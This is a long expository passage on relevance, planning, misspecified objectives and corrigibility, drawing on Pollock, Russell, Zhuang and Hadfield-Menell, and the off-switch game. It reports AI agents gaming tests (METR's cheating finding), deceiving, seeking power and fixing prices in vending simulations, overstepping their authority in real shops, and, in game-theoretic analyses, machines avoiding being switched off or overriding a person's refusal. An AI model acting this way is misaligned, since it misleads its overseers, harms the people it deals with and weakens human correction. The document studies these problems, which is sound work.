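An endless supply of features also doesn't make the task uncomputable. A program for addition handles infinitely many pairs of numbers that nobody has listed. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that no rule generates everything that might matter, as one does for numbers. But an agent responds only to the signals that reach it, and cameras and eyes have a limited number of receptors.

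Jaeger and colleagues also hold algorithms to a stricter standard than organisms. In the fifth step, they claim that no algorithm captures the process completely, though they accept that one may imitate or approximate it. They require only adequate choices from organisms and say that no choice is ever optimal. If a program picked out relevant facts as reliably as a person does, it would meet the standard they set for people. They compare their conclusion to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, but those are proofs about precisely defined systems of arithmetic, and an analogy cannot extend them to bacteria.

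Jaeger and colleagues discuss two existing accounts of how agents pick out what is relevant. In the first, the agent divides its effort among competing goals and strategies, and in the second, it gives more weight to signals that its internal models predict well. They acknowledge that formal versions of both are algorithmic, but object that neither explains where the agent's goals come from. In their view, things can matter only to a being with goals of its own, and having such goals requires a living body that maintains itself and can die.

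They support this with the work of the biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that the parts of an organism produce one another in a circle that no algorithm can fully model. Other theorists dispute this, including Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart, who offered a computable description of such a circle in 2009. Even if Rosen was right, an automated taxi only has to pick out what matters for its passenger's journey, wherever that goal came from. The argument may show that the taxi is not an agent in the biological sense, but not that it will miss something relevant to the journey, such as a cyclist.

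### Pollock's case against optimal plans

An agent that has found the relevant facts must still decide how far ahead to plan. In Pollock's *Against Optimality*, a truck has to deliver a ton of gold and a ton of silver. It can carry both at once, but the weight may damage its springs. To use invented numbers, suppose delivering the gold is worth 100 points and the silver 60, each trip takes away 10, and overloading takes away an expected 40 for damage. Taking the gold alone is then worth 90, the silver alone 50, and both together 110. An agent that compares single trips will overload the truck, though two separate trips would be worth 140. Pollock concludes that agents should choose between plans instead of individual actions.

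Pollock argues that it does not work for an agent such as a planetary rover to adopt a plan only if no competing plan has a higher expected value. Such an agent keeps learning new facts and acquiring new goals, and it cannot redo all its planning each time. It therefore makes local plans, each with a limited purpose, and a local plan can nearly always be extended.

Pollock's example is an office robot that must copy a document and deliver it to either of two offices. Suppose office 1 is closer, so delivering there is worth 10 points, while delivering to office 2 is worth 8. Recharging the battery is worth another 5 and emptying the bins another 4.

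| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Deliver to office 1 | 10 |
| Deliver to office 2, then recharge | 13 |
| Deliver to office 1, then recharge | 15 |
| Deliver to office 2, recharge and empty the bins | 17 |

Each plan is better than the one above it, and the two compete because only one office needs the copy. If the robot can always add another useful errand, every plan has a better competitor, so under the rule the robot may not adopt any plan. Pollock cannot avoid this by banning unrelated additions, because the ban would also rule out the truck's best plan, which combines two unrelated deliveries.

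The series would end with a universal plan, which covers everything the agent will ever do and so can't be extended. But an agent that distinguishes just 300 yes-or-no features of its surroundings would have to plan for 2^300 (about 10^90) situations. Pollock therefore argues that optimality is well defined only for "toy problems", where someone has limited the alternatives in advance.

One of Pollock's own examples weakens the point about size. A table holds 300 blocks, each with a button that makes a robot arm try to remove it. Removing a block earns $100 and each push costs $2. Half the blocks are likely to be greasy, and the arm lifts a greasy block only one time in ten. The player has 300 chances to push a button, and can pay $1 between pushes to see which blocks are left. People quickly find the best plan, which is to push each button once and never look. Each push earns $53 on average,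 while a second push on a block known to be greasy would average only $8.

When Pollock surveyed the planning programs of the time, none could solve this problem. A complete plan that listed a choice for every state of knowledge the player could reach would need more than 10^744 entries, yet a single sentence describes the best plan. Pollock takes this as evidence that planners should ignore most possible states. It also shows that a plan can be optimal and easy to find even when nobody could write out every entry.

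### Locally global planning

Pollock proposes that an agent keep a master plan, which combines all the local plans it has adopted but not yet carried out. The master plan covers only the circumstances included in those local plans, unlike a universal plan. For example, thirty local plans of ten steps each make a master plan of 300 steps.

The agent judges any change C to the master plan M by its marginal expected value,

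MEV(C, M) = EV(M after the change) − EV(M)

and makes the change if this is positive. A change may add plans, remove them or do both. Suppose the truck's master plan is to take the gold and silver together, for 110 points. When the agent thinks of making two trips, it removes the first plan and adds two new ones. The master plan is now worth 140, so the change has a marginal value of 30.

Pollock's agent provisionally accepts any plan that is better than doing nothing and keeps looking for improvements, so no plan is final. It overloads the truck if it has to leave immediately, but switches to making two trips if it thinks of that plan in time. By contrast, a satisficer with a threshold of 100 would keep the overloaded trip even after thinking of a better plan, and one with a threshold of 120 would reject it even if it had no better plan.

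The proposal gives up the search for the best plan but still measures plans by expected value. The agent also needs a way to decide which changes to consider, and some improvements require several changes at once. For example, replacing the overloaded trip with the gold trip alone would reduce the master plan's value from 110 to 90. Pollock assumes that the values of separate plans usually add up and that an agent can detect the exceptions with little computation, but he had not built a planner to test this. His rule also does not determine when to stop improving the plan and act, a question that Russell and Wefald's value of computation addresses.

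### Whether policies or programs escape the argument

A policy already specifies an action for every history the agent might experience, so an errand can't be added to it. "Deliver to office 2 and then recharge" and "deliver to office 1 and then recharge" are parts of different policies. If the actions, observations and time steps are all finite, there are finitely many deterministic policies, so one must be best. Without such limits there may be no best policy. In Pollock's 1983 example, someone who lives for ever and owns a bottle of wine that keeps improving has no best day to open it.

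Pollock replies that no real agent can find the best policy for its whole life, and that the best policy for part of that life may change when the problem is enlarged. For example, a robot that considers only deliveries will prefer office 1, but if the charger is beside office 2, it may do better to go there. Both replies are sound, but the first does not rule out that a best policy exists.

Choosing among programs for a finite machine avoids the argument in the same way. A program that recharges the robot at the right times is one of the programs on the finite list, and its score includes the benefit of recharging. Pollock's argument therefore counts against optimal local plans but not against bounded optimality. The best program might even work by keeping a master plan and improving it.

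Part of his objection still holds. Bounded optimality requires the environments and utilities to be specified, and in an informal situation nobody has yet done this. Different specifications can make different programs best, so a program is optimal only relative to a particular model.

### A shop run by a language model

Language models now deal with many requests that nobody formalised for them, and they handle relevance quite differently from R2D1. For each word it writes, a typical model computes numerical weights for the earlier words in its context window, the stretch of text it can process at once, and draws more on the words with higher weights. It learned how to set these weights during training. It doesn't have to prove that anything is irrelevant, and the size of the window limits the computation for each word.

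Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested how well such a model could run a real business. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in practice, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message, while people did the restocking.

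The programmer Simon Willison quotes some of Claudius's instructions in a post also called *Project Vend*. Claudius had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The instructions also included the approximate capacity of the machine. Claudius's goal and tools were therefore fixed in advance, but the instructions did not list the situations it would face.

Claudius handled some of these well. When someone asked for a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. It started taking orders in advance after a customer suggested it. But the shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that Claudius made too many mistakes to run it. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius merely promised to remember the request. It sold metal cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without checking what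 they had cost. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

Some mistakes persisted after people pointed them out. Claudius gave Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount, although they made up almost all its customers. When an employee questioned this, it announced a plan to end discounts, then resumed them within days. It also kept charging $3 for a drink that was free in a fridge next to the shop. For two days it wrote as if it were a person, and told customers it would wear a blue blazer to deliver their orders.

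In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, browse suppliers' websites and keep records of customers. Its instructions also required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, and Anthropic counts this among the most effective changes. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

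Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive. The number of discounts then fell by about 80 per cent, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have become profitable in spite of the new agent.

The remaining failures often involved a fact that neither agent had considered. An employee proposed fixing the price of a large quantity of onions for delivery in January, and both agents were ready to agree until someone mentioned that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Few human shopkeepers would have thought of that law either. Claudius had less excuse when, after a report of shoplifting, it offered an employee work as a security guard at $10 an hour, which was well below California's minimum wage, though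 it had no authority to hire anyone.

### A boutique and a café in 2026

Andon Labs later ran larger trials. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), it rented a shop in San Francisco for $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to run it. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the logo, chose the stock and hired two people. Luna failed to schedule anyone for opening day but persuaded one of the employees to come in at the last minute. People at Andon Labs helped with the lease and permits.

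After about five months, just over $60,000 was left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The shop had taken in around $20,000, and using the model had cost about as much. Luna set a price of $48 for a book that normally sells for $25, and Andon Labs had to step in several times over employment law. However, the loss is a poor measure of the agent's judgement, because five months' rent comes to $37,500, nearly twice the shop's income, and no human manager ran a similar shop for comparison.

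A café in Stockholm opened in April 2026 with an AI agent called Mona in charge, which ran on Google's Gemini at the time. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made job offers by itself. Landymore describes in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026) how it also arranged the electricity and internet and obtained permits for outdoor seating. But by mid-May it had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, and the café had made $5,700 in sales.

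In several purchases, Mona failed to take relevant facts into account. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches and, according to Landymore, 3,000 rubber gloves. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that earlier orders had dropped out of the model's context window. If she is right, Mona failed to consider those orders because it no longer had access to them, not because it misjudged their relevance.

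By November the café was still not making a profit. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days the model cost at least as much to run as the café took in. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese report, gives one reason. Mona, by then using an OpenAI model, had stopped ordering pastries and other fresh food in the summer because some of it went to waste, and people who came in for lunch walked out. By Pollock's standard, reducing waste this way was a local plan that nobody had checked against the master plan.

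### Shops and computability

Language models run on ordinary computers, so everything they do is computable. When Claudius found a supplier of Dutch drinks, or Mona obtained a permit for outdoor seating, a program picked out relevant facts in a situation that no programmer had described to it. These successes count against the strongest claim of Jaeger and colleagues, that algorithms can solve only problems someone has coded in advance, explicitly or implicitly.

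They could reply that the people who wrote the models' training text did the coding implicitly. The models do depend heavily on human writers, but anyone who learns to run a café from books and colleagues also depends heavily on other people. If every success counts as implicit coding, no observation could count against the claim.

The failures do not prove that relevance is uncomputable either. Claudius did better with newer models, better tools and a checklist, so at least some of its mistakes came from its earlier setup. To prove that no program could do the job, someone would have to define the job exactly and then derive a contradiction from assuming that a program can do it, as Alan Turing did for the halting problem. Nobody has defined "notice everything relevant to running a café" that precisely.

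Even a perfect record would not refute the weaker claim that an algorithm can never capture the whole process. Any trial covers a finite number of situations, and a large enough lookup table could reproduce any finite record of behaviour. For the same reason, watching people run cafés could never show that they do something a program cannot.

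## Objectives that cannot be fully written down

Claudius overlooked many facts about its shop, but its goal of making a profit was always clear. Even a shopkeeper that overlooked nothing could do harm if profit was only part of what its owners wanted. In the fourth edition of their textbook, Russell and Norvig make this their deeper objection to the standard model, in which a machine optimises a given objective.

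Russell and Norvig accept the model for artificial tasks such as chess or finding the shortest path, which come with an objective. A programmer can copy the definition of checkmate from the rules of chess, but nobody has written a comparable definition of good driving.

### The car in the garage

Russell and Norvig point out that a self-driving car told to "reach the destination safely" would have to stay in the garage if it treated safety as a strict requirement, because every trip carries some risk from bad drivers and failing equipment. If safety ranks above everything else, a one-in-a-million chance of injury outweighs any journey, however urgent.

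The designer therefore has to decide how much progress is worth how much risk. Suppose that getting a passenger to the station is worth 10 points and the trip has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a serious injury (the numbers are invented). The car should set off only if an injury counts as a loss of less than 10 million points. If the designer sets the loss at 1 million points, the car will set off, and it will also drive in a way that makes an injury five times as likely if this saves more than 4 points' worth of time. Few designers would be confident that they had chosen the right number.

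Russell and Norvig raise other questions that are hard to answer in advance, such as how much the car may annoy other drivers and how gently it should brake to avoid shaking the passenger. Leaving comfort out of the objective gives it a weight of zero, so a car whose objective covers only time and risk will brake as late as it safely can to save half a second. Russell and Norvig call the task of making the machine's objective agree with people's true preferences the value alignment problem.

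An engineer can correct a flawed objective as long as people notice the mistake and can still change it. If passengers complain about the braking, for example, the engineer can add a penalty for it. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, argues that people are less likely to be able to notice and correct such mistakes as machines grow more capable and leave the laboratory, and he calls the standard model "a mistake". In his view, researchers took a reasonable definition of intelligence for people and applied it to machines. People who are good at achieving their objectives generally benefit because the objectives are their own, but a machine pursues whatever objective somebody gave it, and its success may not benefit anyone.

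### Why stronger optimisation can make things worse

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a mathematical model of a robot whose objective leaves out some of what a person values. The world has L attributes, each of which the person would like to be higher, but the robot's objective mentions only J of them. The main assumptions are:

- The attributes compete for limited resources, so past some point nobody can raise one without lowering another.
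- The robot's score rises with every attribute that its objective mentions and ignores all the others.
- The robot keeps improving its score, and eventually gets as close as possible to the highest score there is.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could lower one of them a little further and use the resources this frees to raise its score.

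The second theorem gives the conditions under which this is disastrous. Write U(s) for the person's utility in state s, and C(s) ≤ 0 for the limit on resources. If the set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact for every u, then the robot will eventually push the person's utility down to any level one cares to name, provided that some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. Loosely, compactness here means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. The result holds for every incomplete objective of this kind and every method of optimising it.

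Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose these start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and nothing can fall below 0 (the starting values and lower limit are invented).

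| Revenue and engagement (the stated objective) | Diversity and well-being | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 16 |
| 6 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 13 | 5.6 | 18.6 |
| 14 | 2 | 16 |
| 14.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

At first the incomplete objective works well. A weak optimiser that got stuck at 10 would give the designers the best possible result, but one that reached the maximum would leave them worse off than when they started. The last gain of 0.1 in the stated objective reduces the total by almost 2. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that discuss limiting a system's power to optimise for this reason.

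The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. In the table the damage stops at 14.1, because diversity and well-being cannot go below 0. Unlimited losses require an attribute that can fall without limit, or at least very far. The trade-offs must also worsen as they continue. If the system could always exchange one point of diversity for one point of revenue, the total would never change, and the compactness condition would fail. The theorem does not specify how long the good phase lasts, but it gives designers a reason not to assume that an objective is sound just because the first improvements were real.

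Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to make the robot hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any rise in its score is a real gain. They admit this is difficult, because it means protecting things that nobody has listed.

The other is to let the person change the objective, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing if the robot may be wasteful, because it could ruin one attribute to raise another by a tiny amount before anyone reacts. The method therefore assumes that the robot lowers an unmentioned attribute only when this helps a mentioned one. The person can then name whichever attributes would bring the most benefit per unit of resources. On the website, raising revenue from 1 to 2 uses 3 of the 100 available units, while raising diversity from 7 to 8 uses 15, so the designers should ask for revenue and engagement first. They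 should switch the system off when all four attributes reach 5. For this to work, the robot must not change the world faster than people can respond, and it must not stop them from changing its objective.

### A test score and a bank balance

A test score is also a stated objective, and in 2026 the gap between a score and what the testers wanted was large enough to spoil a measurement. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the set had over 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time.

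METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting flaws in the test or using methods the task forbids. The estimate depends almost entirely on how one treats these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
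| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range the tests can measure reliably. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR reports that this did not change its conclusions.

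A developer who looked only at how many tests the model passed would overestimate its ability by a factor of more than 20, judged by METR's usual rule. The case does not exactly match Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because the instructions for some tasks did forbid the methods the AI used. METR adds that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

METR also found the result somewhat reassuring. The misbehaviour was fairly obvious, and OpenAI's own monitoring had caught other incidents, which suggests it would also catch worse tendencies. METR would worry more if later models stopped visibly misbehaving, because they might only have learned to avoid detection.

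Andon Labs, which helped set up Claudius's shop, also runs simulated businesses with a single stated goal. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the main test, in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and handles refund requests. Its score is its bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, against $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Opus 4.6 did so partly by treating people unfairly. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes deceptive and power-seeking behaviour by Opus 4.6 and two later models as they tried to win. Andon Labs found no such deception by Opus 4.8, which also took part in fewer price cartels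 but earned less.

That looks like the trade-off in the website example, with honesty as the unmentioned attribute. But Opus 4.8 also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, a separate test, so it may have earned less for reasons unrelated to its honesty.

Conduct did not improve steadily from one model to the next either. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 joined price-fixing agreements in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten even if both models were equally likely to fix prices. In a later test, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on the same simulated street. They began to coordinate their prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the minimum it had proposed. Vending Times' *AI models collude,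 break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182.

The instructions may have encouraged this conduct. *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published by the fan site Claude World, reports that the models were told to "do whatever it takes" to maximise the balance. Someone given that instruction in a board game would readily mislead the other players, and a model might likewise treat a simulation as a game. The tests are better evidence of how models behave when an operator states only one goal than of how the same models would run a real shop.

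TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* recommends that companies add explicit limits to an instruction such as "maximize profit", including bans on making false claims to suppliers, fixing prices with competitors and refusing valid refunds. These rules are sensible, but they only add to the list of attributes that the objective mentions. An agent that followed all of them could still offer a security guard less than the minimum wage, as Claudius did.

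### A machine that does not know the objective

Russell proposes that the machine pursue people's objectives instead of a fixed one. It should remain uncertain what those objectives are and treat what people do and say as evidence. A vending agent told to "maximise the balance" would treat the instruction as partial evidence of what the operator wants. Before agreeing prices with a competitor, it would consider how likely the operator was to object, and might ask.

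Researchers call the mathematical version an assistance game. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell describes it as a game with two players, a person and an AI system, who share the person's goal. The person knows the goal, but the system must learn about it by interacting with the person. Russell explains that the system starts with a probability for each goal the person might have and revises these probabilities during the game.

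Uncertainty about the goal would make no difference if the machine could never learn more about it. The machine could maximise the average of all the possible utility functions, as in the standard model. Once it can obtain evidence about the person's preferences, maximising that average is no longer enough, because the best action may be to gather the evidence first. Russell adds that such a machine will generally avoid changing things whose value to people it doesn't know.

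### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off. It needs no instinct for survival. In Russell's example, a robot that has to fetch the coffee cannot do so if it is dead. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether uncertainty about the objective removes this reason. Their robot has three choices:

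- It can act immediately, bypassing the person's control.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce what it plans to do and let the person decide whether to allow it or switch the robot off.

Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) works through a numerical example from Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). Alice's AI assistant is considering booking her an expensive hotel. It doesn't know what the booking is worth to her, and treats every value from −40 to 60 as equally likely. Booking without asking therefore has an expected value of 10, and doing nothing has a value of 0.

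If the assistant asks, Alice will approve when the value is positive, which has a probability of 60 per cent. The average value in those cases is 30. She will refuse in the other 40 per cent of cases, which are then worth 0. Asking is therefore worth

0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18

The gain of 8 over booking immediately comes from the bookings that Alice prevents. There is a 40 per cent chance that she would dislike the hotel, at an average loss of 20, so the expected loss avoided is 0.4 × 20 = 8. The calculation is the same as for the taxi's traffic report, with Alice's answer as the information.

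Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, asking is never worse than the robot's other options. It is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good for the person and some to its being bad, even if it is nearly certain which is true. If the assistant estimates that the booking is worth between −10 and 90, booking immediately is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The assistant should therefore still ask, although the gain has shrunk from 8 to 0.5.

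### When the person can be wrong

Alice may misread the price or say yes out of politeness, or the assistant may mishear her. Neth assumes her answer is wrong with a fixed probability ε, whatever the booking is worth. Asking is then worth 18 − 26ε in the first case and 40.5 − 41ε in the second.

| Chance that Alice's answer is wrong | Asking, value from −40 to 60 | Asking, value from −10 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
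| 0% | 18 | 40.5 |
| 1% | 17.7 | 40.1 |
| 2% | 17.5 | 39.7 |
| 10% | 15.4 | 36.4 |
| 35% | 8.9 | 26.2 |
| *Booking without asking* | *10* | *40* |

The uncertain assistant should keep asking Alice unless she is wrong more than about 31 per cent of the time. For the confident assistant, the limit is about 1.2 per cent. If it thought the booking was worth between −1 and 99, one wrong answer in 10,000 would be enough reason to stop asking.

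Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already considered people who make mistakes. They give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. But they assume that people err mainly when little is at stake. In their formula, the person allows an action of value U with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a higher β means a less reliable person. If β is 5, Alice wrongly refuses a booking worth 20 less than 2 per cent of the time, but wrongly accepts one worth −2 about 40 per cent of the time.

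This assumption makes a large difference. When the value lies between −10 and 90, Alice now gives the wrong answer about 6 per cent of the time, five times the error rate at which Neth's confident assistant stops asking. Yet asking her is still worth about 40.2, slightly more than booking immediately, because most of her mistakes do little harm. The error rate at which a machine stops asking therefore depends on whether people's mistakes fall on the decisions that matter, which cannot be determined by counting mistakes.

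Neth also distinguishes between learning from Alice's answer and deferring to it. A machine that hears her answer but is free to ignore it can never expect to do worse than one that doesn't listen. Suppose the assistant asks Alice and she says no, her answers are wrong 2 per cent of the time, and the hotel's value to her lies between −10 and 90. The assistant now puts the chance that she would like the hotel at only 16 per cent. But booking gains 45 on average if she would like it and loses only 5 on average if she wouldn't, so its expected value is still about 2.8, and the assistant books the hotel despite her answer.

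### Deference that depends on a calculation

Russell's machine still maximises expected utility, so it defers to people only when deferring has the highest expected value. This may be tolerable for a hotel booking. Neth borrows a more serious case from Russell, a plan that would halt climate change but permanently turn the sky orange. A machine confident enough in the plan, and doubtful enough of people's answers, would carry it out without asking.

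One can reply that such a machine would be right to go ahead, because if it knows what people want better than their answers reveal, deferring makes them worse off on average. Neth grants that this reasoning looks acceptable if the machine starts with reasonable probabilities. But people turned to uncertain machines because they could not write down the right objective, and he sees no reason to think that writing down the right probabilities over objectives will be easier.

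The assistant's probabilities can also omit a possibility. Suppose Alice's former husband owns the hotel, and staying there would be worth −200 to her (another invented figure). An assistant that only considers values down to −10 gives −200 zero probability, and no answer from her can raise it. When she refuses, the assistant concludes that she either mildly dislikes the hotel or has made a mistake. It is like the cook who has never thought of salmonella, except that the possibility it has missed is a preference.

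Alice could also explain what she wants, since people in an assistance game can state preferences and give instructions as well as press a switch. However, extra sources of information do not always favour deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who deliberately kept their game simpler than real life, point out that a robot with another way to learn what the person wants might disable its switch, learn, and then decide for itself.

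Even a machine that considers a complete range of preferences can infer the wrong ones if it misunderstands how people behave. Russell gives the example of a machine watching someone lose at chess. If it assumes that people always choose the best means to their ends, it will conclude that the player wanted to lose. The machine therefore needs an accurate account of the kind of human limits that Simon studied. Russell also lists other open problems. People's preferences change, so it is unclear whether the machine should serve the preferences they have today or those they will have in ten years. The machine might also change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Finally, most decisions affect many people, who want different things.

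Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of a person's preferences will defer to that person only if the person never errs. A robot that learns successfully becomes more certain, so it has less reason to defer as it improves. A very uncertain robot will let people switch it off, but it will also be bad at working out which actions to propose. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance between the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when it is exactly as uncertain as its evidence warrants, and that extra uncertainty loses more value when the robot has more actions to choose from.

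A perfectly rational person can still lack information. In the original game, she knows exactly what the action is worth to her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* allows the person and the machine each to know things that the other does not, and finds that even a machine assisting a perfectly rational person will sometimes avoid being switched off. Suppose the taxi's sensors detect that the brakes of the lorry behind have failed, and the passenger, who cannot see this, is about to order a stop. The taxi does better for the passenger by preventing the order from taking effect. An outsider would struggle to tell this taxi from one that had misread its sensors.

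### Does the guarantee matter?

Neth also argues that a machine may refuse information, even when it is free. A theorem I. J. Good published in 1967 shows that free information never makes an agent expect to do worse, provided that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to revise its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Some theories of rational choice let an agent give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and such an agent may avoid evidence that could mislead it. Real machines also cannot be sure of following Bayes' rule, since exact inference is NP-hard. Neth argues that if an agent has any chance of revising its beliefs incorrectly, there is some situation in which it should refuse free information.

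He considers the reply that such failures would be rare. He answers that one failure could be enough if the machine does something irreversible, and that people mislead one another about their preferences too often for anyone to assume that failures will be rare. A proof based on strong assumptions, such as perfect access to people's preferences, may therefore not apply to any real machine, while one based on weak assumptions applies widely but guarantees very little.

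This is a strong objection to calling such machines provably beneficial, but a weaker objection to preferring them to the standard model. Alice's uncertain assistant has a good reason to consult her even if she is wrong a quarter of the time, whereas an assistant with a fixed objective of booking the hotel has none. Neth regards his conclusions as compatible with teaching machines what people want as they go along. He also notes that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility, so neither the theorem nor his objections apply to them directly.

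Some researchers would rather build deference into agents directly than derive it from uncertainty, but this is harder than it sounds. *The shutdown problem* (2024) presents theorems suggesting that agents meeting some harmless-looking conditions will often try to prevent people from pressing the off switch, or try to make them press it, even at some loss to themselves.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes replacing the single objective with five separate ones in strict order of priority. Deferring to people comes first, followed by keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, limiting side effects and, last, doing the task. Nayebi proves that an agent with these priorities accepts correction in a version of the off-switch game with incomplete information, and extends the guarantee to longer interactions. The agent's deference does not depend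 on uncertainty, so becoming confident gives it no reason to stop deferring.

The designer still has to define each of the five objectives. A strict order of priority also kept the self-driving car in the garage, because any reduction in risk, however small, outweighed the whole journey. Similarly, an agent that could always limit its side effects slightly more by doing less would never start work. The designer therefore has to define the higher-priority objectives so that an agent can satisfy them completely and still do something useful.

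## Whether a rational agent must have a utility function

Russell and Norvig claim that any rational agent has a utility function. The claim rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, which applies only to agents whose preferences obey four axioms. No utility function of the usual kind describes the preferences of a self-driving car that stays in the garage because it ranks safety above everything else. With such a function, the car would accept a small enough chance of an injury to reach the station, however many points an injury subtracted. Russell and Norvig's claim therefore holds only if such a car does not count as rational.

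### The four axioms

The axioms concern preferences between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with known probabilities. An outcome that is certain counts as a lottery with one entry.

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
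- **Independence:** if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C with the same probabilities.

The car in the garage violates the continuity axiom. It prefers a safe arrival to staying at home, and staying at home to an injury, but it values no gamble between a safe arrival and an injury exactly as much as staying at home.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences obey all four axioms, each outcome can be given a number, its utility, so that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. Savage's cook, for example, prefers a six-egg omelette to a five-egg one, and a five-egg one to none. By the continuity axiom, some chance of a six-egg omelette, with no omelette otherwise, is as good to her as a five-egg omelette for sure. If that chance is 80 per cent, utilities of 10, 8 and 0 fit her preferences.

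Independence then lets us replace a five-egg omelette in any gamble with an 80 per cent chance of a six-egg one. A coin toss between a five-egg omelette and nothing becomes a 40 per cent chance of a six-egg omelette, with an expected utility of 4. Every lottery over these outcomes reduces in this way to some chance of a six-egg omelette, so one number for each lottery is enough to rank them all. Only the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, so utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0 would work equally well.

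The puzzle by Maurice Allais, on which Savage's answers violated his own axioms, tests independence. In the first choice, people can take $1 million for certain or a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. In the second, they can take an 11 per cent chance of $1 million or a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Many take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. But the choices differ only in the 89 per cent chance that both options share, which yields $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Independence requires people to ignore whatever both options share, so no utility function fits this pair of answers.

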